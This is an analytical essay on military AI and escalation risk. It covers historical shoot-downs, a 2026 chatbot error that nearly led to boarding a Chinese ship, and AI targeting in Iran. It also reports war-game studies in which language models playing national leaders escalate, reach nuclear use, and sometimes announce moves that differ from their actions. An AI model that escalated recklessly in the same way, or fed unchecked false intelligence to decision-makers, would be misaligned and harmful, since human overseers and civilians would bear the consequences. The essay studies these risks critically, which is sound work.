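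There is some evidence that countries may choose a calmer posture when fast equipment keeps them from feeling defenceless. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. Horowitz and colleagues think leaders were more comfortable doing this because computers could reportedly restore the wartime targets in ten seconds. The arrangement still carried some risk, since Russian missiles would reportedly return to their wartime targets if someone launched them without a flight plan.

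Better warning could help in a similar way. Software can search far more satellite images and radio signals than analysts can, and it may show that an enemy is not preparing to attack. If it makes surprise harder, it also reduces the advantage of striking first. But it will be better at spotting unusual activity than at explaining it. A country preparing a first strike may look much like one that fears a first strike and is preparing to launch on warning. SIPRI likewise distinguishes tracking a missile, which follows physical laws, from judging what a government intends.

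Automation can also protect a country's ability to retaliate. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that uncrewed aircraft could relay orders if an enemy destroyed satellites, and that communication networks could repair themselves after an attack. A government that expects its orders to get through has less reason to launch on warning. Such a government might also keep uncrewed nuclear bombers in the air, where a first strike could not easily destroy them. American B-2 crews have flown missions of up to about 40 hours, while an uncrewed aircraft has flown for 80. But nobody on board could take control if something went wrong. In 2011 an American stealth drone came down in Iran, and the consequences would have been much worse if it had carried a nuclear weapon.

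Losing a machine may also cause less anger than losing a person. Leys compares two incidents from 2016. Iran's detention of ten American sailors in January caused a public outcry in the United States, while China's seizure of an American underwater drone in December drew a muted reaction. A leader who does not face demands for revenge can respond with a protest instead of an attack, which makes the crisis less likely to escalate.

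Uncertainty about whether a machine malfunctioned could even help governments back down. Leys imagines a Russian air-defence battery shooting down a Turkish jet with several politicians on board. Russia says the automatic targeting system may have malfunctioned, and nobody can prove otherwise. The United States, Turkey's ally, does not want a war, so it could treat the shooting as a possible accident and call for inspections. Leys recognises that this excuse has limits. Turkey might hold Russia responsible anyway, and Russia might find it easier to shoot on purpose if it expected others to accept the excuse.

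Leys concludes that autonomous weapons may make crises over disputed territory "more likely but less dangerous", because leaders will send machines where they would not have risked pilots. As with the stability-instability paradox, the total danger could still rise if such crises became common enough.

Replacing soldiers with machines can also weaken deterrence, because losing machines matters less than losing people. American troops in South Korea help deter an attack partly because their deaths would make it very hard for the United States to stay out of the war. If robots replaced them, Leys argues, South Korea might doubt the American promise of defense and seek nuclear weapons of its own.

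Governments' choices about how to use automation will depend partly on how safe they already feel. Horowitz and colleagues expect a country with secure nuclear forces to avoid risky automation, because it has little to gain from faster retaliation. A country that fears losing its forces may accept more accidents in return for a better chance of striking back. Horowitz repeats this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), and adds that more capable AI may make nuclear forces more reliable in some cases and encourage overconfidence in others, so it will not steadily make them safer or more dangerous. The countries most likely to take the risks of automation are therefore those whose fear already makes a crisis unstable.

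### What Washington and Beijing want from speed

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, ordered the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The strategy memo, Department of War (2026), says that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that AI systems may not do what people intend.

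Much of the memo concerns how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, which is different from how quickly weapons react. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. But some of the projects concern combat. One, called Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents that help manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it). Another will test new ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled weapons. The Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy* links the two kinds of speed, because it treats keeping pace with private companies as a way to maintain "decision superiority on the battlefield".

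Fast adoption affects how predictable weapons are more than how quickly they react. The memo lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers", and creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law. If a model changes every few months, officers will have less chance to learn how it fails, and what they learned about the last one may no longer apply. The memo calls for officials to measure how fast they deploy systems and complete operations, but sets no measure of how easily a person could stop one. It does not order anyone to let AI choose when to fire.

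China's armed forces want faster decisions too. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. Some sought software to combine reports from many sensors, recommend actions and help select targets. One project sought to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another asked for a battlefield network with very short delays. The PLA also hopes such tools will make up for weaknesses it sees in its officers, who may then be less able to question the tools' advice.

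Several PLA requests resemble the fictional system of 2018. The PLA wants software that uses news, social media and business data to predict unrest and political tension and support strategic decisions. Probasco and colleagues warn that this could complicate signalling in a crisis, because an American message might reach Chinese leaders only after software had interpreted it together with other data. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm. Software designed to avoid missing an attack would produce more false alarms, as in Schelling's model of warning systems.

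Speed also matters in Chinese military doctrine, which calls for paralysing an enemy by striking its sensors, communications and command systems. Such an attack works best at the start of a war, so it increases the advantage of going first. An American commander who expected one would have reason to disperse forces early or to let weapons act on their own if they lost contact with headquarters.

These documents show what the two governments want, which may differ from what they have. The Chinese requests were mostly small and experimental, often with deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapon. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype about military AI's power to transform deterrence. But if American planners believe that China will soon decide in seconds, and Chinese planners believe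 the same of the United States, both have a reason to remove checks even before either has built such a system.

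## What have automated systems done in real confrontations?

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The airliner was on a short scheduled flight to Dubai. About seven minutes after take-off, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

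The ship had Aegis, a system of radars and computers that tracks aircraft and guides missiles to them. Aegis could fire automatically in one of its modes, but the captain, Will Rogers, authorised this launch himself by turning a key. Navy investigators later compared the ship's data tapes with what sailors had told Rogers in the final minutes before the launch.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
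|---|---|---|
| **Altitude** | about 12,000 feet, climbing | about 7,800 feet, descending |
| **Speed** | about 380 knots | about 450 knots |
| **Transponder code** | civilian | one used by Iranian F-14 fighters |

The machine's data were correct. A sailor had probably left his equipment set to the area around the airfield, so it picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground there. Once someone had called the airliner an F-14, others interpreted later data to fit that identification. The display made this easier because it gave altitude as a number without showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The investigators blamed stress and an unconscious distortion of the data.

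Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The airliner did not answer his crew's radio warnings. He also had a recent example of the opposite mistake. The frigate USS Stark had not fired in its own defence when an Iraqi jet hit it with two missiles in May 1987, killing 37 sailors.

The Vincennes case is stronger evidence that a person in the loop is an unreliable safeguard than that computers start fights. Rogers had nearly four minutes and accurate data, but he was already in a gun battle and expected an attack. The crew would have done better to believe their computer. An on-screen arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing might have saved it.

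Iran did not attack the American fleet in response. None of its weapons were set to retaliate automatically, and the government complained to the United Nations instead. Iran was also losing ground in its long war with Iraq, and it accepted a UN ceasefire resolution 15 days after the shootdown. Many Iranian officials thought the Americans had shot down the airliner on purpose, and some historians believe this helped persuade Iran's leaders to stop fighting before the United States joined the war against them. If so, the mistake made Iran more afraid of an American attack, but Iran was too weak to gain anything by striking first.

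### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies whatever its radar detects. Depending on the mode, the system either recommends a target and waits for the crew's approval, or fires by itself unless the crew stop it. American forces used the Patriot in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, mainly against short-range ballistic missiles.

On 23 March a British Tornado was flying back to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew believed the missile was coming for them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which made it harder to check with anyone else, and the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. A British inquiry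 found that the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

A second Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18C on 2 April and killed its pilot. Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, a paper for the American research organisation CNA, writes that the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile and recommended firing. In his account, the operator trusted the system too much and approved, despite having information that the target was not a missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, however, an officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution, and the system, which was in automatic mode, fired as soon as they were. The people involved did not realise that they had given it permission to shoot.

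Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion, or 18 per cent, shot down friendly aircraft. The other nine were against Iraqi missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. The error rate therefore looks high per engagement but very low per flight. The rate per engagement also depends on how many real attacks there are. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles and the Patriots had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been about 2 per cent of engagements.

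In a crisis short of war, there are no real attacks, so any shot an air-defence system fires is a mistake. Suppose two rivals fly a combined 41,000 patrol sorties along a disputed border in a year, each watched by the other's air defences. At the 2003 rate, the defences would shoot down two aircraft, and each side would have to decide whether the other had meant to do it.

The British and American governments did not face that problem because they were allies. They could compare records, change procedures and accept that the shootings were accidents. An incident on 24 March, between the two shoot-downs, came closer to an exchange between machines. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose equipment warned the pilot that a missile battery was targeting him. He fired a radar-seeking HARM missile and hit the Patriot's radar. Nobody was hurt, and the battery did not fire back. The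 pilot made the decision to fire, but he was acting on a machine's warning about another machine.

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, but shortly before the operation, officials checked the report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

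According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the mistake began when an analyst at a special operations command asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated widely in the military.

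The second step may have done as much harm as the first. American officers had become suspicious in June 1980 because the missile counts on their screens were erratic. The chatbot's error reached commanders in a tidy document in the usual format, with no such warning signs. Using AI a second time also did not check the claim, because the second step only rewrote the result of the first.

All of this rests on unnamed sources. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which quotes CNN's text at length, shows that the more dramatic details have less support. Four people told CNN about the plan to intercept the ship, and two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said military aircraft were in the air. Only one source said the report had "almost started a war".

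The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. An official told the Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning" (Ornedo, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, 2026). The same official promised rigorous verification of all intelligence in a statement to a Spanish news agency (Europa Press, *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia*, 2026). China had not commented by then. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to questions (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

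The claim that the report almost started a war is probably too strong. In 1993 American intelligence wrongly concluded that another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was carrying chemical weapon ingredients to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but nobody fired. An armed boarding at sea during a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed search in port, since the crew might have resisted or a Chinese warship might have been nearby. Even so, a war between the US and China would have required several more people to make bad decisions.

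The Yinhe case also shows that intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without a chatbot. With AI, they can make it more easily and more often. One of CNN's sources said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster".

The 2026 false alarm came from a machine, but it was not the beginning of a flash war. People read the report, planned an operation, and sent up aircraft, and at each stage someone could have asked where the claim came from, as someone eventually did. An earlier check would have helped, as would a label telling commanders that a chatbot had supplied the key finding. Slower machines would not have helped, because the operation already moved at human speed.

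Officials caught this error, but that is little evidence of how many they miss. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* also reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before and the armed forces had no common rules for catching them. An undetected error can look like a successful operation, particularly if the target is destroyed and nobody can inspect it afterwards.

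### Choosing targets in Iran

The United States also used AI in the same war to choose what to bomb. Its main tool was the Maven Smart System, which searches satellite images, drone video, social media and other data for people and objects of interest. The Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, reports that Maven includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and that the military also uses Claude to simulate battlefield scenarios.

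Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and about 5,000 afterwards, according to findings by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that in the first 24 hours of the war the software produced hundreds of strike coordinates and helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets.

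The military says that commanders always make the final decision, but the increase in speed affects how carefully officers can check each target. If 100 officers checked Maven's targets in ten-hour shifts, each officer would have an hour per target at 1,000 targets a day, but only 12 minutes at 5,000. That is enough time to look at an image and read a summary, but perhaps not to telephone someone who knows the area.

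In late February an American missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed about 175 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said his forces had used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets but that people had approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. The article also cites reports that an American intelligence database still listed the building as a military site years after it had become a school.

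Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that former officials and others familiar with the bombing blamed people rather than AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes findings that fit this view. Investigators reportedly found that the military had missed an analyst's note about the school and that its computer systems did not share information. But human and machine error may be harder to separate than Albergotti's sources suggest. A person who fails to update a database makes the original mistake, but a system that turns the database into targets five times as fast leaves less time to catch it.

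Despite the speed of the campaign, machines did not escalate the war. American leaders had already decided to attack Iran on a large scale, and the software helped them carry out that decision. Iran had no comparable system generating targets in response.

The government and its supplier, Anthropic, disagreed, however, about how far to take automation. Desmarais (2026), in *AI on the battlefield*, reports that Anthropic refused to remove guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon cancelled the company's contract and turned to OpenAI.

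### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

Ukraine and Russia have gone further in letting weapons act on their own, mostly because of jamming. A small attack drone usually depends on a radio link to its pilot, which tends to fail close to the target, where the enemy's jammers are strongest. Both armies therefore use drones that can finish an attack alone. A pilot selects a vehicle on the screen, and software keeps the drone on course for the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that this software raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Much of the development happens close to the fighting. Military Times interviewed Ukrainian operators who build semi-autonomous targeting systems and use them at the front.

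In most of these attacks, a person still chooses the target and stays involved until the final seconds. The Russian drones that hit Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 were more autonomous, but their attack did not trigger an automatic Ukrainian response.

The two sides also use drones to hunt each other's drones. These fights can be very fast, but they are unlikely to grow. A drone that destroys another drone in the air does no damage on the ground, so the enemy's weapons have no new attack to respond to. In the earlier model, the response gain is close to zero for these interceptions, as it is for Patriots that shoot down ballistic missiles.

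The war in Ukraine is a weak test of the risk of flash war. Both armies were already fighting with most of what they had when these drones arrived, so the machines could do little to widen the war, and leaders were not trying to keep a crisis from turning violent. A better test would be a tense border where both sides had put autonomous weapons on alert and neither government wanted to shoot, but no such confrontation is publicly known.

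No well-documented case shows two automated military systems escalating against each other. The encounter between the F-16 and the Patriot came closest, but a pilot made the decision to fire. Warships and air-defence units have used automatic modes for decades, so the lack of such cases is some evidence that automated weapons don't easily set each other off. But these modes have mostly been used against missiles or against enemies without similar systems. Exchanges between computer networks would also be harder for outsiders to see, and a government that suffered one might keep it secret.

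### Do common fears misread how armies work?

Lewis argued in the CNA paper that several common fears about AI are misplaced, including that it will destroy humanity, that nobody will be accountable for its actions, and that it cannot tell soldiers from civilians. The paper concludes that these fears either depend on technology that does not exist or leave out how armies use weapons. A soldier or a weapon never acts alone, because commanders plan the operation, rules limit when anyone may fire, and engineers test the equipment beforehand.

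Lewis thinks that armies can reduce the risks of AI by moving important decisions to a calmer stage. Evidence for this comes from Afghanistan, where General Stanley McChrystal made protecting civilians a priority when he commanded the international forces. Planners began studying normal activity in an area before an operation and placing snipers in advance so that troops would need less artillery. This left soldiers with fewer decisions to make under pressure, and the forces killed fewer civilians.

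The case of the Chinese ship partly supports Lewis, because officials outside the analyst's office caught the error before anyone boarded. But the error arose at the calm stage, when nobody was shooting at the analyst, and the old database entry listing a school as a military site had been there for years. Moving decisions earlier makes an operation safer only if people check the early work, and recent research gives some reason to doubt that they will. Defense One (2026) describes a Wharton study in which people who used language models spent less and less time examining the answers, and relied on the answers even when they knew them to be wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". Their subjects were not intelligence officers, who have more training and more to lose, but the analyst in CNN's story seems to have behaved in much the same way.

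The wider system can also cause the mistake. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed their training, and their computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad. Lewis knows this history and uses the F/A-18C as an example of overconfidence. Lewis mainly objects that public debate neglects such ordinary dangers. The paper does not list flash war among the exaggerated fears, and Lewis warns that autonomous systems that lose contact with their commanders increase the risk of "inadvertent actions leading to escalation between States". The paper therefore answers fears of killer robots with wills of their own better than it answers the argument about interacting machines.

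Part of Lewis's argument is also out of date. Lewis dismissed several fears because they required general AI, a system that can handle many kinds of problem, and cited an estimate that it might be 50 to 250 years away. Eight years later, the American military was using one language model to analyse targets, produce intelligence and simulate battles. Such a model can mislead an analyst without having intentions of its own, and it can make mistakes in far more kinds of work than the narrow systems Lewis had in mind.

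The institutions that Lewis relied on are changing too. Lewis counted slow procurement as a safeguard because an average American programme took 91 months to go from the first study of requirements to a usable system, which gave engineers time to find faults. Hegseth's 30-day target for new commercial models leaves far less time for that. CNN reported that military and intelligence organisations were using different AI tools with different safety procedures, and Schuler notes that they had no single standard for verifying what the tools produced. Lewis's argument still holds for a weapon that has been tested for years and whose crew know its faults, but it is much less reassuring for a chatbot that has been in use for only a month.

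## What do war games and simulations show about machines and escalation?

There is no public record of two automated forces escalating against each other, so researchers have staged such confrontations as games. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a game set in a future East Asia where China is the strongest power, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance it, and every side has AI and autonomous weapons.

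The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, published an account of the game's moves. After China announced that it would impose its will on the region, an American cyberattack cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the AI system that advised its commanders. Japan and the United States then held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully automatic, and China watched. Next, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans. When that failed, China used submarines and drones to keep Japanese ships in port, and an uncrewed cargo ship sank. The allies sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some uncrewed ones.

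The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China responded with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleet, which withdrew with some damage and casualties. China declared victory, and the American players said they would have considered attacking its carriers next. Yuna Wong, who led the study, recalls in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the designers had wondered whether robots might just destroy each other without anyone caring, but that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature".

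RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The published moves better support a different explanation, that the two sides misread each other. The Americans could not see the point of a one-ship blockade, and China may have thought that attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk. The most serious steps, sinking the submarine and attacking the fleet, look like the players' choices rather than a rapid exchange between machines. A single game can show that such a sequence is possible, but not how likely it is.

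Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had to signal resolve. If real commanders did this, more weapons would be able to fire without approval when a crisis was most tense.

### When the other side shoots down a drone

The war games in Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) seem to show the opposite. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to the same incident. Katunia, a fictional country, had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring American ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a similar plane whose crew of four had died.

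None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, and one agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and shows of force, and some players joked about the loss. All three of the other teams recommended a strike, and two of them also planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, even with only seven teams. If three teams would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost, random assignment would have put exactly those three in the crewed group only once in 35 times. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who on average chose a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. This was true even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths alone don't explain the difference.

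The two studies are easier to reconcile if we separate who makes the decisions from who is in danger. In Lin-Greenberg's drone games, people chose the response and only a machine was lost. According to the Sasakawa account, RAND thought this combination was the least likely to escalate, and expected the highest risk when machines made the decisions and people were at the front. China's position in RAND's game was closer to the second combination. The sharpest escalation in that game came after a crew died, as Lin-Greenberg's results would suggest.

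RAND's players also lost several machines, while Lin-Greenberg's teams responded to only one loss. One of his drone teams threatened to use force if Katunia caused another loss, and he expects repeated losses to bring stronger responses. The restraint his teams showed is therefore weak evidence that they would hold back after several losses.

Japan and the United States showed restraint by keeping people in charge and mostly putting machines at risk, but this left China to decide when to escalate. Drones may also tempt governments to start confrontations because none of their own people are at risk. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, a report on a talk by Lin-Greenberg, says he expects drones to make conflicts more frequent but generally less intense. Leys reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons.

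Uncrewed systems can also make a threat less convincing. RAND found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) reports that players in Lin-Greenberg's research sometimes chose a crewed bomber over an uncrewed one because it showed "skin in the game", though many teams asked to send both. However, losing a crewed aircraft is also more dangerous.

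### The Stanford war games

The Hoover Institution at Stanford has run crisis games about AI for several years. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing a senior Chinese commander in one of them in late 2025. In the game, American and Chinese ships crowded the waters around Taiwan, and the Chinese navy wanted to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of all its ships. The hub had been right 95 per cent of the time in tests. At that rate, it would have a 64 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 20 independent decisions.

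Keating's team switched the hub on but required a person to give the final order to fire. A few days later in the game, the hub malfunctioned, fired on an American ship anyway and killed some of those on board. The two countries were soon close to war.

All the groups kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became, which is some evidence against the idea that frightened leaders will hand control to machines. But the players in Keating's group were Washington staff and China experts in a comfortable conference room, and real Chinese commanders might choose differently. The malfunction also bypassed the human approval that the players had chosen as a safeguard, so the game shows what might follow such a failure but not how often human approval would prevent one.

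*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a closely related game with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The players advised the American president on a confrontation near Taiwan between an aircraft carrier group and many small Chinese militia boats. They first set rules for using a new AI weapon, then responded after it misfired and killed some of the militia.

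The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy, its crew's training, and whether China seemed to want escalation or the status quo. Only China's apparent aim had a detectable effect on the players' choices. This is worrying because it suggests advisers might set much the same rules for reliable and unreliable weapons.

### Early tests with language models

Researchers then began using language models as the players. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues simulated eight fictional countries over 14 days, with one model making the decisions for all eight in each run. Each day the countries chose from 27 kinds of action, from negotiations to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios and scored every action, giving −2 points for de-escalation and 60 for a nuclear attack.

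The five models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama-2 Chat. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) reports that almost all of them tended to escalate aggressively, sometimes to the point of using nuclear weapons. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's war games and worked on the study, told Hirsh that it was "almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation".

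Rivera's simulations had no human players for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o the same game as their 214 experts, with 80 simulated games for each setup. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models were less like the experts, although they were more capable in general.

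All three models had a stronger preference than people for holding fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing than people to use the AI weapon, but only to help pick targets.

When Lamparth and colleagues had the models write out a team's discussion, the simulated advisers agreed far too easily to resemble real people arguing. Describing all the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the results.

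The wording of the briefing did matter. The president's instructions were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. Adding them made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese boats, and made GPT-4 and GPT-4o less likely to choose some of the options for holding fire. The instruction to protect troops may have had the most influence because it came first. An instruction meant to calm a crisis could therefore fail if it follows a more urgent one.

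### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

The most detailed recent test is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Newer models have since replaced all three.

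On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced its own, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Both models chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a score of up to 1,000 but showed the models only written descriptions.

The simulation also included accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that took the action knew the escalation was accidental. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games.

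In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield. In 16 games, at least one side threatened or carried out a strategic nuclear attack, which is aimed at the enemy's homeland. However, the models differed a good deal.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further** | 86% | 79% | 64% |
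| **Threatened a strategic attack or went further** | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| **Reached all-out nuclear war** | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| **Wins against other models, no deadline** | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| **Wins against other models, with a deadline** | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing options just below it. In one of those games, it described its choice as tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets". Accidents are more dangerous near the top of the escalation ladder. A final nuclear warning may be only one step below a full attack, whereas even three steps up from a diplomatic protest is still far from war.

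The opponent also mattered. In a scenario about defending an ally, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening a strategic attack, while GPT-5.2 playing itself went no further than nuclear signalling in 40 turns. How far a crisis escalates therefore depends on how both sides respond, just as the two booksellers' prices depended on both of their formulas.

In one scenario about fear of a first strike, Claude played against Gemini, reasoned that each side might be misreading the other's defensive preparations as an attack, and chose to de-escalate. When Gemini played the same scenario against GPT-5.2, it launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn. Claude's reasoning resembles Schelling's, but a handful of games is too few to show how reliably any model would reason this way.

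### What did the deadlines change?

Nine of the games had no stated deadline, and 12 had to end by a particular turn. GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between the two. It used nuclear weapons one of the six times it played a side without a deadline and all eight times it played with one. The median of its most severe actions rose from 175 on Payne's scale (nuclear posturing) to 900 (above a threat of strategic attack).

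In one 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic attack and won. Claude had relied on ten turns of behaviour, but GPT-5.2 acted differently once it was close to losing. An army could make the same mistake if it judges an opponent's software by how it behaves in peacetime.

A deadline of this kind is different from a lack of time to think. The models could reason for as long on turn 11 as on turn 1, but by turn 11 the known deadline meant that they would soon lose if nothing changed. Under Powell's theory, a side might attack on its last turn if it considered losing the crisis worse than a nuclear exchange.

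The games with deadlines also used different scenarios. Games without deadlines were about alliances and shifts of power, while most games with deadlines involved threats such as the fall of a government or an enemy first strike. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. To separate them, a researcher would need to run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

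### Did the rules reward escalation?

Payne found that no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action the models took was to return to the starting line, which they chose 45 times. Payne suggests that they may have learned in training to escalate but not to give in, or may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

A simpler explanation is the game's scoring. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was wider. A side that made a concession lost territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much. The first side to build a large enough lead won. Real governments sometimes gain by escalating, but they can also gain from a compromise, and this game gave its players little reason to seek one.

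The briefings may also have pushed the models toward aggression. One included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude repeated this warning when explaining why it had to act. Another described a leader as unpredictable, and models playing that leader then wrote about using their unpredictability as a weapon. Payne points out that the three models behaved very differently with the same briefings, so the wording cannot explain everything. But it could still have made all of them more aggressive.

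*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) offers some evidence that AI models' goals affect whether they escalate. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had AI models play two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The models could propose any move and set their own aims. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again when one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

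The researchers ran each version only a few times, and unlike in Payne's games, the models set their own goals and wrote their own moves. They propose several hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing one feature at a time. If the goals explain most of the escalation, a military could reduce it by rewriting the model's instructions, but that might not be enough if the model itself is the cause.

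Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think the models' training is a likely cause. Much of the published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and much less is about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after a few weapons have been used. To deter their enemies, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public and mostly keep their doubts private, so models learn from the public version.

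Fiction could have a similar effect, since a novel about a nuclear crisis is more exciting if the crisis gets worse. None of these experiments tested this, but a researcher could by training copies of a model on different mixtures of novels, strategy texts and accounts of successful diplomacy, then giving them all the same crisis.

A model may also repeat history instead of responding to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic war games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier. Running such a model a thousand times would give a precise estimate of how often it invades Russia, but would not show whether it was responding to the situation in the game. This is also a reason to be cautious about simulated Cold War crises, which resemble many in the models' training data.

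### From a simulated leader to a real adviser

Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and according to AI Frontiers, no government is likely to do so. The more realistic concern is that decision-makers will ask the models for advice. Keating notes that the American general commanding in South Korea has said he regularly consults ChatGPT on his decisions.

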